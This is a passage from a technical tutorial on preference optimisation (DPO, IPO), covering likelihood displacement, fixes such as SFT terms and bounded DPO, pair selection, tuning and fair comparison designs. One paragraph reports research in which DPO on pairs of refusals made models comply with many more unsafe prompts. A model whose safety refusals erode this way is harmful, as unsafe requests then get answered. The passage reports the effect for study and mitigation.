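The dataset contains labels rather than these probabilities. However, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that fitting $h$ to the labels by least squares leads to the same policy. The target is $1/\tau$ if the first answer of a pair won and 0 if it lost. Counting each pair in both orders gives

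$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h_\theta-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+h_\theta^2\Big]=\Big(h_\theta-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\text{constant},$$

so the IPO loss is $\big(h_\theta-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$. Its gradient contains the same difference between chosen and rejected terms as DPO's, multiplied by $2\big(h_\theta-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)$. This factor is zero at the target and changes sign beyond it, so a pair that overshoots moves back. DPO's weight shrinks but never reaches zero.

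### A two-answer example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and both methods use a coefficient of 0.1. If the judge always prefers the first answer, DPO can keep lowering its loss by increasing the margin. The first answer beats a random draw from the pair with probability $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1=0.75$, and the second with probability 0.25. IPO's margin is the difference between these probabilities divided by the coefficient, $0.5/0.1=5$ nats, which gives the first answer a probability of $\sigma(5)=99.3\%$.

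If the judge prefers the first answer 80% of the time, DPO's optimum satisfies $\sigma(0.1h)=0.8$, so $h=10\log4=13.9$ nats. IPO fits a target of +5 on 80% of the labels and −5 on the other 20%, so its optimum is the average, 3 nats.

| Judge prefers the first answer | DPO's best margin | Probability of the first answer | IPO's best margin | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
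| always | no limit | approaches 100% | 5 nats | 99.3% |
| 80% of the time | 13.9 nats | 99.9999% | 3 nats | 95.3% |

In the second row, DPO gives the second answer a probability of about one in a million, although a fifth of the labels favour it. But the same coefficient regularises the two methods by different amounts. DPO with $\beta=0.46$ would also stop at 3 nats on the 80% labels. A comparison that sets both coefficients to 0.1 therefore partly compares a large move from the reference model with a small one. The first row is the only one where IPO does something that DPO cannot match at any $\beta$.

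The first row is the usual case because most datasets have one label per pair. Even if people preferred one answer 80% of the time, three independent labels would all favour it about half the time ($0.8^3=0.51$), in which case DPO's optimum for that pair would again be infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a separately trained reward model usually underfits such labels and so keeps its rewards finite, a form of regularisation that DPO loses.

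Their experiments support the theory only on a small scale, in problems with three or four possible actions and no language models. Whenever one action won all its comparisons, DPO ended at an all-or-nothing policy regardless of the regularisation coefficient, while IPO's policy stayed near the reference under strong regularisation. In a language model, limited training stops DPO well before the margin becomes infinite, so IPO's practical advantage could be smaller than the table suggests.

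IPO's fixed target also has drawbacks. The target is 5 nats whether the refund answer that scored 2.1 is paired with the one that scored −1.9 or the one at 1.8. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that a fixed target strengthens the signal on nearly tied pairs and weakens it on clear ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\tau)$, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours that answer.

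### Likelihood displacement

Both losses depend only on the margin, so neither guarantees that the chosen answer becomes more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.40, the rejected one 0.10 and all other answers together 0.50. The table compares two possible results of training, with both coefficients set to 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | Margin (nats) | DPO loss | IPO loss | SFT loss |
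|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 25.0 | 0.92 |
| Policy A | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 3.91 | 0.52 | 1.2 | 1.61 |
| Policy B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 0.63 | 13.1 | 0.22 |

Policy A makes the chosen answer half as likely, but DPO and IPO both give it a lower loss than policy B. This drop in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. The probability lost from the pair went to other answers, which no judge compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's regularisation is incomplete because the loss controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model.

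Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, only two of which appear in the preference pairs. At $\tau=0.1$ and with one-sided labels, IPO requires a ratio of $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, between those two. A policy can reach zero loss whether it gives those two answers 99% of the total probability or 1%. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution requires the pairs to cover every answer the reference model can give, which no real dataset does.

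### Where the probability goes

The loss permits displacement, and shared parameters help explain why training produces it. A model computes the probabilities of all answers from the same parameters, so lowering one answer's probability also affects others. If it instead stored a separate adjustable score for every answer, a small DPO step on one pair would always raise the chosen answer's probability.

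*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect for single-token answers. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, by a vector for that token. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction can favour an unrelated token.

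In a two-dimensional example, No has the vector (−1, 0.5), Never has (−1.5, 0) and Yes has (1, 0.5). Training the model to prefer No over Never moves the hidden state in the direction (0.5, 0.5). The score of Never falls by 0.75 and that of No by 0.25, so No rises relative to Never, as intended. But Yes gains the most, because its score rises by 0.75.

Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer No over Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and Yes was among the tokens that gained most. They call this outcome catastrophic. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer Yes over No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lower-case "yes", an outcome they call benign. They found similar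 displacement with IPO.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a gradient step lowers the log-probability of the last. With a step size of 1 on the token scores, the probabilities become 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The last token loses less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gains about ten, mostly from the two in the middle. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer therefore mainly raises the probability of the most likely one.

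In a pair of one-token answers, the upward push on the chosen token would cancel this side effect. But in longer answers, the downward push after the first differing token acts on text that only the rejected answer contains. Ren and Sutherland measured the effect in Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from public datasets. The log-probabilities of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all fell. They also tracked the most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. The log-probability of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a larger rise than SFT produced for the chosen answer (−130 to −90).

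The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answer is unlikely under the policy. Rejected answers sampled from the model itself, as in the running example, are therefore a better choice than answers from another model or a person. Displacement can still occur with these samples when the chosen and rejected answers are similar.

### When displacement does harm

Displacement does little damage if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues infer that this is often true in general instruction following, where DPO has improved many models. Mathematics is riskier because few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

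The harm is clearest with refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt, marked refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the share of training prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on pairs of two refusals moved probability to compliant answers, much as training on "No" and "Never" moved it to "Yes".

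Pal and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the Smaug models, attributed displacement to pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues tested that explanation against a measure based on hidden states, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

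In models trained on subsets of 512 preference pairs with different CHES scores, the chosen answers' log-probability fell more when the score was higher. Edit distance did not predict the fall. Computing the CHES score takes one pass of the model over the dataset.

### Repairs, and how they mix in imitation

The common repair adds an SFT term on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

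In the table above, the combined loss at $\alpha=1$ is 2.13 for policy A and 0.85 for policy B, so it favours B, the policy that raises the chosen answer. At $\alpha=0.01$, it favours A.

This repair makes the method part DPO and part imitation. The push on the chosen answer now has the coefficient $\beta\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)+\alpha$. Cho and colleagues note that at the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, imitation contributes at least ten times as much to this coefficient as DPO. At the start of training it contributes twenty times as much (1 against 0.05), and the ratio grows as DPO's weight shrinks.

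These figures assume that the SFT term is a sum over tokens. If the code averages over tokens instead, $\alpha=1$ on a 500-token answer equals 0.002 on the sum, and DPO's initial push is 25 times as strong as the SFT term's. Two papers can therefore report the same $\alpha$ for very different mixtures. If the combined loss beats plain DPO, the gain may come from the SFT term, so testing whether the rejected answers help also requires a comparison model trained on that term alone.

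Pal and colleagues proposed a fix called DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues object that a sufficiently low probability for the rejected answer can outweigh the penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 5, policy A's loss in the example rises to 0.67, above policy B's 0.63. But if A also reduced the rejected answer's probability to one in a million, its loss would fall to 0.39.

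Their method, bounded DPO, limits how much the policy can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely. It replaces the policy's probability for that answer with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. With equal weights, policy A's margin becomes −0.01 nats and policy B's becomes 0.98 nats, so B has the lower loss without a separate imitation term. They prove that, with these weights, the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability if there is a single pair and the loss falls steadily.

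Changing the data can also work. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than an added SFT term did. However, discarding 95% of the pairs is practical only if pairs are easy to collect. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against dropping difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and orders the training data as a curriculum. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term.

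Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so DPO squeezes the distribution less when it pushes them down. Before DPO, their model won 47% of comparisons with a model given SFT on the chosen answers only. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

Another approach to displacement is to change the divergence in the original objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that a divergence must meet to resist displacement, but leaves open whether meeting it is sufficient. The paper also proposes a loss, SquaredPO, that reduced displacement in experiments.

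### Which samples to pair

With N scored answers per prompt, the usual choice is to pair the best with the worst. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) does this and cites earlier work in which five samples per prompt were enough for large gains. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also pairs the highest score with the lowest. Its judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so ties are common, and a prompt can have up to two rejected answers. The developers drop any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to stop the model from learning length instead of quality.

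More samples don't necessarily make this recipe better. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased N from 5 to 200 for four Llama and Mistral models, and results on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fluctuated or fell. They then drew 200 answers per prompt and selected seven: the best, the worst, and the five closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each model on each of the 21 possible types of pair, which took 84 runs.

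The best results usually came from a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected answer two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. When the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%. Best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so easy to recognise that the model learns little about ordinary mistakes.

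The problem hardly arises at N = 8. The refund answers have a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the worst, at −1.9, is almost two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of roughly 30 samples averages that far below the mean, and the worst of 200 averages about 2.7 standard deviations below.

For larger N, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all N answers and rejecting the worst of five random ones. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so this rule only roughly approximates their best setting. Results still improved with N up to a point. The rule also gives DPO the same chosen answers as best-of-N imitation, so the training data for the two methods differ only in the rejected answers.

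When a checker labels the answers, each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer. *Q-Reflector* (2026), a study of models that check actions in graphical interfaces, sampled five answers for each of 880 training examples. Removing duplicates and keeping at most two rejected answers per example left 559 pairs. The study selected answers only by their final verdict, so a chosen answer could contain a faulty explanation, as can also happen in filtered imitation.

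Any set of preference pairs also leaves out most possible answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO's gradient has no term that directly raises the probability of a good answer missing from the pairs. That probability can rise only through changes to shared parameters, which can also make bad answers more likely.

### Strength, learning rate and epochs

In DPO, $\beta$ determines how quickly the weight on a pair falls as the margin grows. The weight reaches half its initial value at a margin of $\log(3)/\beta$, which is 11 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 110 at $\beta=0.01$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further. $\beta$ also scales the whole gradient, but optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant scale factor.

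Since DPO has no finite optimum on pairs with only one label each, the learning rate and the number of steps help determine where the policy ends up. A run at $\beta=0.1$ for three epochs may move the policy further than one at $\beta=0.05$ for one epoch. It makes sense to tune $\beta$ and the learning rate together and to start with one epoch. Ren and Sutherland found that long DPO runs make even the desired answers less likely, and that a longer SFT stage beforehand makes this worse.

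In IPO, $\tau$ directly sets the target margin, which is 5 nats at $\tau = 0.1$ and 50 at $\tau = 0.01$. Longer training is therefore less likely to make the margin too large, though displacement can continue after the margin has settled. As with $\beta$, the meaning of a published $\tau$ depends on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens. If it averages them, a target of 5 corresponds to a summed margin of 2,500 nats for two answers of 500 tokens each, which would severely damage most models.

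### What to log during training

The loss and the margin both improve during displacement, so they can't be used to detect it. The most useful additional check is to plot the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers separately.

| What to plot | Warning sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratios of chosen and rejected answers | both fall while the margin grows | likelihood displacement |
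| Log-probability of the model's most likely tokens | rises fast while other tracked answers fall | squeezing, often followed by repeated phrases |
| Margin on training pairs and on held-out pairs | only the training margin keeps growing | overfitting to the labels |
| Training loss | DPO stays near 0.69, or IPO near $1/(4\tau^2)$ | pairs too similar, or learning rate too low |
| KL divergence on fresh samples | keeps rising after the win rate has peaked | too many steps, or too weak a penalty |
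| Length of fresh samples | rises steadily | length bias in the pairs |

Displacement may not show up in a short trial run, because the chosen answers' log-ratio can rise before it falls. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of vision-language models, this log-ratio rose briefly under DPO and then declined, with a marked drop after step 1,000.

A falling chosen curve also doesn't show which tokens caused the fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens. If one token drops from probability 0.5 to 0.0001, the whole answer's log-probability falls by 8.5 nats, making the answer 5,000 times less likely even if no other token changes. Plotting the median change per token beside the sum distinguishes this case from a general decline. Reading a few dozen fresh samples at each checkpoint shows whether the answers that gained probability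 are harmless rewordings or worse answers.

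## How to make the comparison fair

A comparison of supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs with offline preference optimisation is fair if the two arms differ only in the loss and in the use of the rejected answers. In many published comparisons, the arms also differ in the source of the answers, the starting model or the amount of tuning, and any of these differences can determine which method performs better.

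### A gain that came from the answers

In 2023 a common recipe was to fine-tune a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then improve it with DPO on preferences from GPT-4. Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked whether the second stage caused the gains in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Their models are obsolete, but the flaw they found can occur with any teacher and judge.

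The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the preference arm, they fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the other 90%, they paired an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4 pick the better one, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Pairing two of the model's own answers is more common, but the mixed pairs gave better results. For the two SFT arms, they trained on all the prompts, using GPT-3.5's answers in one arm and GPT-4's in the other.

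The test was AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. GPT-4, given the same instructions both times, was the critic in training and the judge in testing. This should have favoured the preference arm, because it had trained on GPT-4's verdicts.

Training on GPT-4's feedback improved models first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, in some cases by more than ten points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this two-stage training for every base model, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek. For Mistral 7B, Sharma and colleagues report that DPO added 14.4 points to the GPT-3.5 baseline, while replacing GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's added about 20. PPO added at most 3.4, perhaps because compute was limited. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher,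 critic and judge.

In this first comparison, the SFT arm trained on GPT-4's full answers, while the preference arm was given only GPT-4's choice between two weaker answers, so the result does not show that imitation is the better method. A second experiment was fairer because GPT-4 wrote the answers for the initial 10% and one answer in every pair, which gave both arms its text for every prompt. DPO then gave little or no improvement over SFT on GPT-4's answers alone. However, Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but only one learning rate and one $\beta$ for DPO, so better DPO settings might have revealed a gain.

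Swapping the preference data between two base models gave the clearest figures for individual models. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after DPO, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

| Model trained with DPO | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the pairs moved the win rate by less than three points, while changing the base model moved it by more than 23. Llama's gain from feedback was therefore probably small because of the model itself, not its sampled answers. The large effect of the base model also makes a result from one base model weak evidence about another.

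### Why imitating a better teacher can win

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a bandit problem, a single-step decision with 100 possible actions ranked by their true reward. A teacher's actions centre on the 80th percentile and a student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 actions drawn from the teacher. To produce the other, they draw 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, label each pair by true reward, fit a reward model and use the closed-form solution to compute the best policy for $\beta=0.1$.

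The imitating policy gets a higher average reward, although it spreads its choices more widely and copies the teacher's mistakes. Preference training improves the student, but the student almost never samples the best actions, so the labels contain little information about them. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ would let the policy move further from the reference policy, but it would also let the policy exploit errors in the learned reward. Preference training could do better than imitation if the student's samples included enough actions above the 80th percentile.

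In the running example, both arms learn from the model's own eight answers, so neither has a stronger teacher to imitate. The bandit therefore gives no reason to expect one arm to beat the other. It does suggest that developers whose judge is a strong language model could have the judge write answers as well as score them.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People who write thousands of answers may not put much effort into each one, but they can still recognise a better answer than they would have written, so their preferences can add information that their written answers lack. Comparing two answers is also less work for a person than writing one, whereas a language model may need more tokens to read two full answers than to write one. Earlier studies had also found clear gains from human feedback over SFT.

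### The same prompts and the same answers

Both arms need access to all the sampled answers, because choosing from fewer lowers the ceiling on imitation's win rate.

Matching the prompts is harder when the judge is a checker. In the earlier example with mostly right answers, about 4,300 of the 10,000 prompts supply an imitation target but no pair, because the model solved them in all eight attempts. Imitation would do 43% of its training on these prompts, while DPO would skip them. A win for DPO could then come from better prompt selection, which imitation could also use. Running imitation on only the 5,700 shared prompts rules out this explanation. A second imitation run on all 10,000 is still useful to a developer who only wants the best pipeline.

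*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a comparison when the methods train on answers from different sources. The study trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the same code, optimiser and learning rate for every method. SFT beat DPO by 54.4% to 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but DPO beat SFT by 83.9% to 76.4% at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to model size. However, SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO used pairs of the model's own answers. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 75.8% before training, so it may have had little left to learn from the reference solutions but more to learn from its own errors. SFT on the model's own correct answers would have tested that explanation.

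### The same filter

If the imitation arm drops prompts where every answer is poor, the preference arm should drop them too. Otherwise DPO learns to prefer bad answers to worse ones, and part of the imitation arm's lead comes from cleaner data.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a filter can help DPO. Before each epoch, the current model writes one new answer to every prompt. A reward model scores the new answer and the chosen answer, and the filter discards the pair if the new answer scores higher. The new answers never become training targets. The reward model is trained on the same preference pairs, so the filter needs no extra labels.

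A 2024 experiment tested filtering for DPO on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is small and old by current standards. A quarter of the training answers came from Anthropic's dialogue datasets and the rest from the fine-tuned model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the filter raised DPO's win rate over the fine-tuned model from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness, averaged over three training seeds. Unfiltered DPO could therefore lose to filtered imitation by a similar margin because of the filter alone.

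In a separate experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on data of mixed quality did about as well as plain DPO on uniformly good data. The filtered runs could last up to ten epochs, compared with five for plain DPO, though each filtered epoch covered fewer pairs. Morimura and colleagues compared their method mainly with plain DPO, so their results do not show whether SFT on the chosen answers that survived filtering would have improved the model as much.

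The filter would matter less in the running example. The best-of-N formula implies that it would discard about a third of pairs built from two samples but only about 11% of pairs built from eight. The discarded share would rise as the model improved.

### The same starting model

DPO usually starts from a fine-tuned model. If supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs starts from the base model, the comparison includes the effect of DPO's extra training stage.

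Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show how large that effect can be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and measured win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the same benchmark with a stronger opponent.

| Training | Starting point | Win rate |
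|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answers | base model | 6.7% |
| ORPO with its built-in SFT term | base model | 14.8% |
| ORPO without that term | after SFT | 24.1% |
| DPO | after SFT | 23.4% |

DPO leads ORPO by 8.6 points when ORPO is used in its original form. Moving ORPO's imitation term into a separate first stage removes that lead. The difference came from how the two pipelines used supervised fine-tuning, and the preference losses themselves performed about equally well.

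The table also contains a direct test of whether DPO adds anything after imitation, because the SFT stage used the chosen halves of the pairs that DPO trained on next. DPO added 16.7 points, but it had an extra epoch of training, and the search over learning rates and coefficients covered the preference stage much more thoroughly than the SFT stage. A second epoch of SFT seems unlikely to have closed such a wide gap, but a fair comparison would include one. The chosen answers also came from other models, so the result may not apply to imitating a model's own best samples.

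The SFT stage does not need much data. In another experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, before preference training. Using 10% of it, about 21,000 conversations, gave nearly the same final quality as using all of it. Going from 3% to 5% more than doubled the score. This supports Sharma and colleagues' decision to reserve only a tenth of their prompts for SFT. It also suggests that if the preference arm starts from a raw base model and skips SFT, it will look worse than it should.

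### Equal tuning effort

Tuning each method with equal effort is fairer than giving both the same settings. The learning rates that suit SFT are often much higher than those that suit DPO, so a shared value will favour one of them.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO across a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$ on five Qwen3 models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting was rated about 295 Elo points above the worst, meaning it would win 84.5% of comparisons between the two. The best setting was only 176 points above the SFT model it started from, a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst settings were below that model. With the same data and loss, a researcher could therefore conclude either that DPO beats SFT or that it harms the model, depending on the setting chosen. SFT was less sensitive to the learning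 rate. In a sweep of five values, a broad range worked and only the highest clearly damaged the model.

Settings that work well for one model or dataset can work badly for another. The setting that worked best at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine shared settings at 4 billion. At both 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for one preference dataset was the worst of the nine for another. Each setting was run with only one training seed, so some of these reversals may be noise, but they are a good reason to tune on the target model and data.

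Validation loss is also a poor guide to which setting is best. On the chat benchmarks, the setting with the lowest loss scored, on average, 62% of the way down from the best setting to the worst. Stopping runs early did work, and it takes less compute. The ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90 across all benchmarks. A developer can therefore start many short runs and finish only the most promising.

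Under-tuning can hurt methods other than DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning, which, despite its name, trains on both chosen and rejected answers. Its original version has no $\beta$. Adding one and tuning it raised the method's win rate on a summarisation task from 43.8% to 87.2%, compared with 91.2% for DPO. When they tuned eight preference methods in a similar way, they found that most of the claimed advantages over DPO disappeared. At 8 billion parameters, losses that compare the two answers directly, such as DPO and IPO, still did better than losses that treat each answer separately.

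Tuning should use different prompts from the test set. Suppose a developer measures 12 equally good models on 500 prompts each and reports the best win rate. If the errors are independent, that figure will be about 3.6 points too high on average, compared with about 1.9 points for the best of three models. A method tuned with 12 trials would therefore gain almost two points by luck over one tuned with three. Measuring only the selected models on fresh prompts removes this advantage.

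### Compute

DPO's extra training compute matters less once the total includes sampling and judging. Processing or generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Suppose every answer in the running example has 300 tokens, the judge is the same size as the policy, and prompts are short enough to ignore. The table gives the compute in millions of operations per parameter.

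| Step | Filtered imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 80,000 answers | 48 | 48 |
| Judging them | 48 | 48 |
| Reference model's log-probabilities | 0 | 12 |
| One epoch of training | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 114 | 144 |

DPO takes 2.7 times as much compute to train as supervised fine-tuning, but only about 26% more in total. The extra 30 units of compute would be enough to generate two and a half more samples per prompt for the fine-tuning arm. That would raise the ceiling on its win rate by only about two points, so the difference in compute in a single run is unlikely to explain a large gap in win rate.

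Tuning changes the totals because each new setting requires another training run but no new samples. With 12 full runs per arm, the totals are 312 for imitation and 540 for DPO, assuming that the developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities once and reuses them. A comparison at equal compute would use the difference to give imitation more settings, epochs or samples. Real costs also depend on hardware, since generating text one token at a time uses a processor less efficiently than training does.

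### The judge

A judge's biases can favour one method even if neither gives better answers. The best-documented bias is towards length. In the earlier length example, the best of eight answers averages about 343 tokens and the worst about 257. A model that imitated the best answers perfectly would also average about 343. DPO also learns from the average difference of about 86 tokens within each pair, and nothing in its loss stops the model from writing even longer answers. If the test judge also prefers longer answers, it will score DPO higher for the extra length.

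A length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written equally long answers. AlpacaEval 2 calculates it with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict partly from the difference in length, and then sets that difference to zero. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 on the log-odds scale, and the regression attributes 0.30 of this to length. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

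Controlling for answer length can change a conclusion. For Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report a raw win rate of 28.6% for ORPO and 23.7% for DPO. With length control the figures are 28.3% and 26.8%, so most of ORPO's lead disappears. For the 3-billion-parameter model, length control reverses the order, though both gaps are small enough to be noise. Length control can also penalise answers that are better because they are longer and include something the user needed. Reporting both win rates and the average length of each arm's answers lets readers see how much the result depends on the correction.

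Language-model judges can also favour whichever answer comes first, or text that resembles their own. The order bias is simple to correct by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as a tie. The bias towards similar text is harder to remove, and it matters most when one arm imitates the judge's model family, as in the GPT-4 experiments above.

Using one judge for both training and testing rewards a model for learning that judge's mistakes. For best-of-eight imitation, the possible overstatement is about 11 points, based on the earlier figures. Preference training can move further towards the judge's preferences, so it may benefit even more. Sharma and colleagues had a good reason to accept this bias, since it made their finding in favour of SFT more convincing, but in most comparisons it only makes the result harder to trust.

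A second judge is therefore worth using. Morimura and colleagues labelled their generated training answers with one reward model and tested with both that model and GPT-4o, and the filter helped according to both. Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, however. Mahadik and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Gemma model judge the same answers from models trained with nine DPO settings. The two judges' rankings of the settings correlated at 0.90 or higher for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion. Mahadik and colleagues note that the two judges could share the same biases. All nine settings also used DPO, so judges that agree on them might still disagree when comparing DPO with imitation, because the two methods can produce different styles. A few hundred comparisons by people are a useful check on both judges.

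Automatic checkers can also be biased, usually towards a particular format. In Li's study, the 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% when the checker required an exact answer format and 62.9% when it searched the text more flexibly. After training, the best method at that size reached 18.4% on the strict measure, which mainly reflects how well the model had learned the format. At 7 billion parameters, the strict checker understated the SFT model's accuracy by 3.9 points, about half of DPO's lead.

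### A minimal four-arm design

The smallest design that separates the main explanations has four arms. All four start from the same model, and the three trained arms use the same 80,000 scored answers. For the refund question, the arms would train as follows.

| Arm | What it learns from the refund question | Training cost, one run (imitation = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | nothing | 0 |
| Filtered imitation | the answer that scored 2.1 | 1 |
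| Preference training | the answers that scored 2.1 and −1.9 | 2.7 |
| Imitation, then preference training | first the answer that scored 2.1, then the pair | 3.7 |

The starting model shows whether any training helped. Without it, a developer could mistake the less harmful of two methods for a useful one, as might have happened with *Olmo 3*, where SFT on the chosen answers made the model worse. The second and third arms use the same chosen answers, so any difference in their results comes from the rejected answers and the loss that uses them. The fourth arm shows whether the methods work better together. It should use the imitation model as its reference model and reuse the original pairs. Sampling new pairs from the imitation model might work better, but then only this arm would get new data.

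Before training, the developer sets aside two groups of prompts, one for tuning and one for the final test. If a minimum score removes a prompt from the imitation set, the developer also removes that prompt's preference pair. For DPO, four learning rates and three values of $\beta$ give 12 settings. Running all 12 for 30% of an epoch and finishing the best three takes as much compute as 5.7 full runs, or about 217 units with the reference model included. The same compute is enough for 12 epochs of imitation, which covers four learning rates for one epoch each and the same four for two epochs each. The fourth arm needs its own DPO search because the best settings may change with the starting model.

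The developer can use the reward model that scored the training answers to choose among settings, but should use a different judge for the final result. That judge compares imitation with preference training on the same test prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders, and then compares each method with the starting model and the combined arm. The developer reports raw and length-controlled win rates for every comparison.

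If the training judge is a language model that can answer customers' questions well, a fifth arm should fine-tune the model on the judge's own answers to the same 10,000 prompts. Sharma and colleagues found this method very effective, and it needs only 10,000 answers from the judge instead of 80,000 scores.

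## How many test prompts and training runs a comparison needs

Suppose the developer in the running example trains one model by filtered imitation and one with DPO, and a judge prefers the DPO model's answers on 53% of 500 test prompts. The DPO model may well be better, but the result could have been 49% with another 500 prompts, or with a second DPO run on the same pairs in a different order. Testing on more prompts reduces the error from the choice of prompts, but only more training runs reduce the error from the training itself.

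### Chance in the prompts and chance in the training

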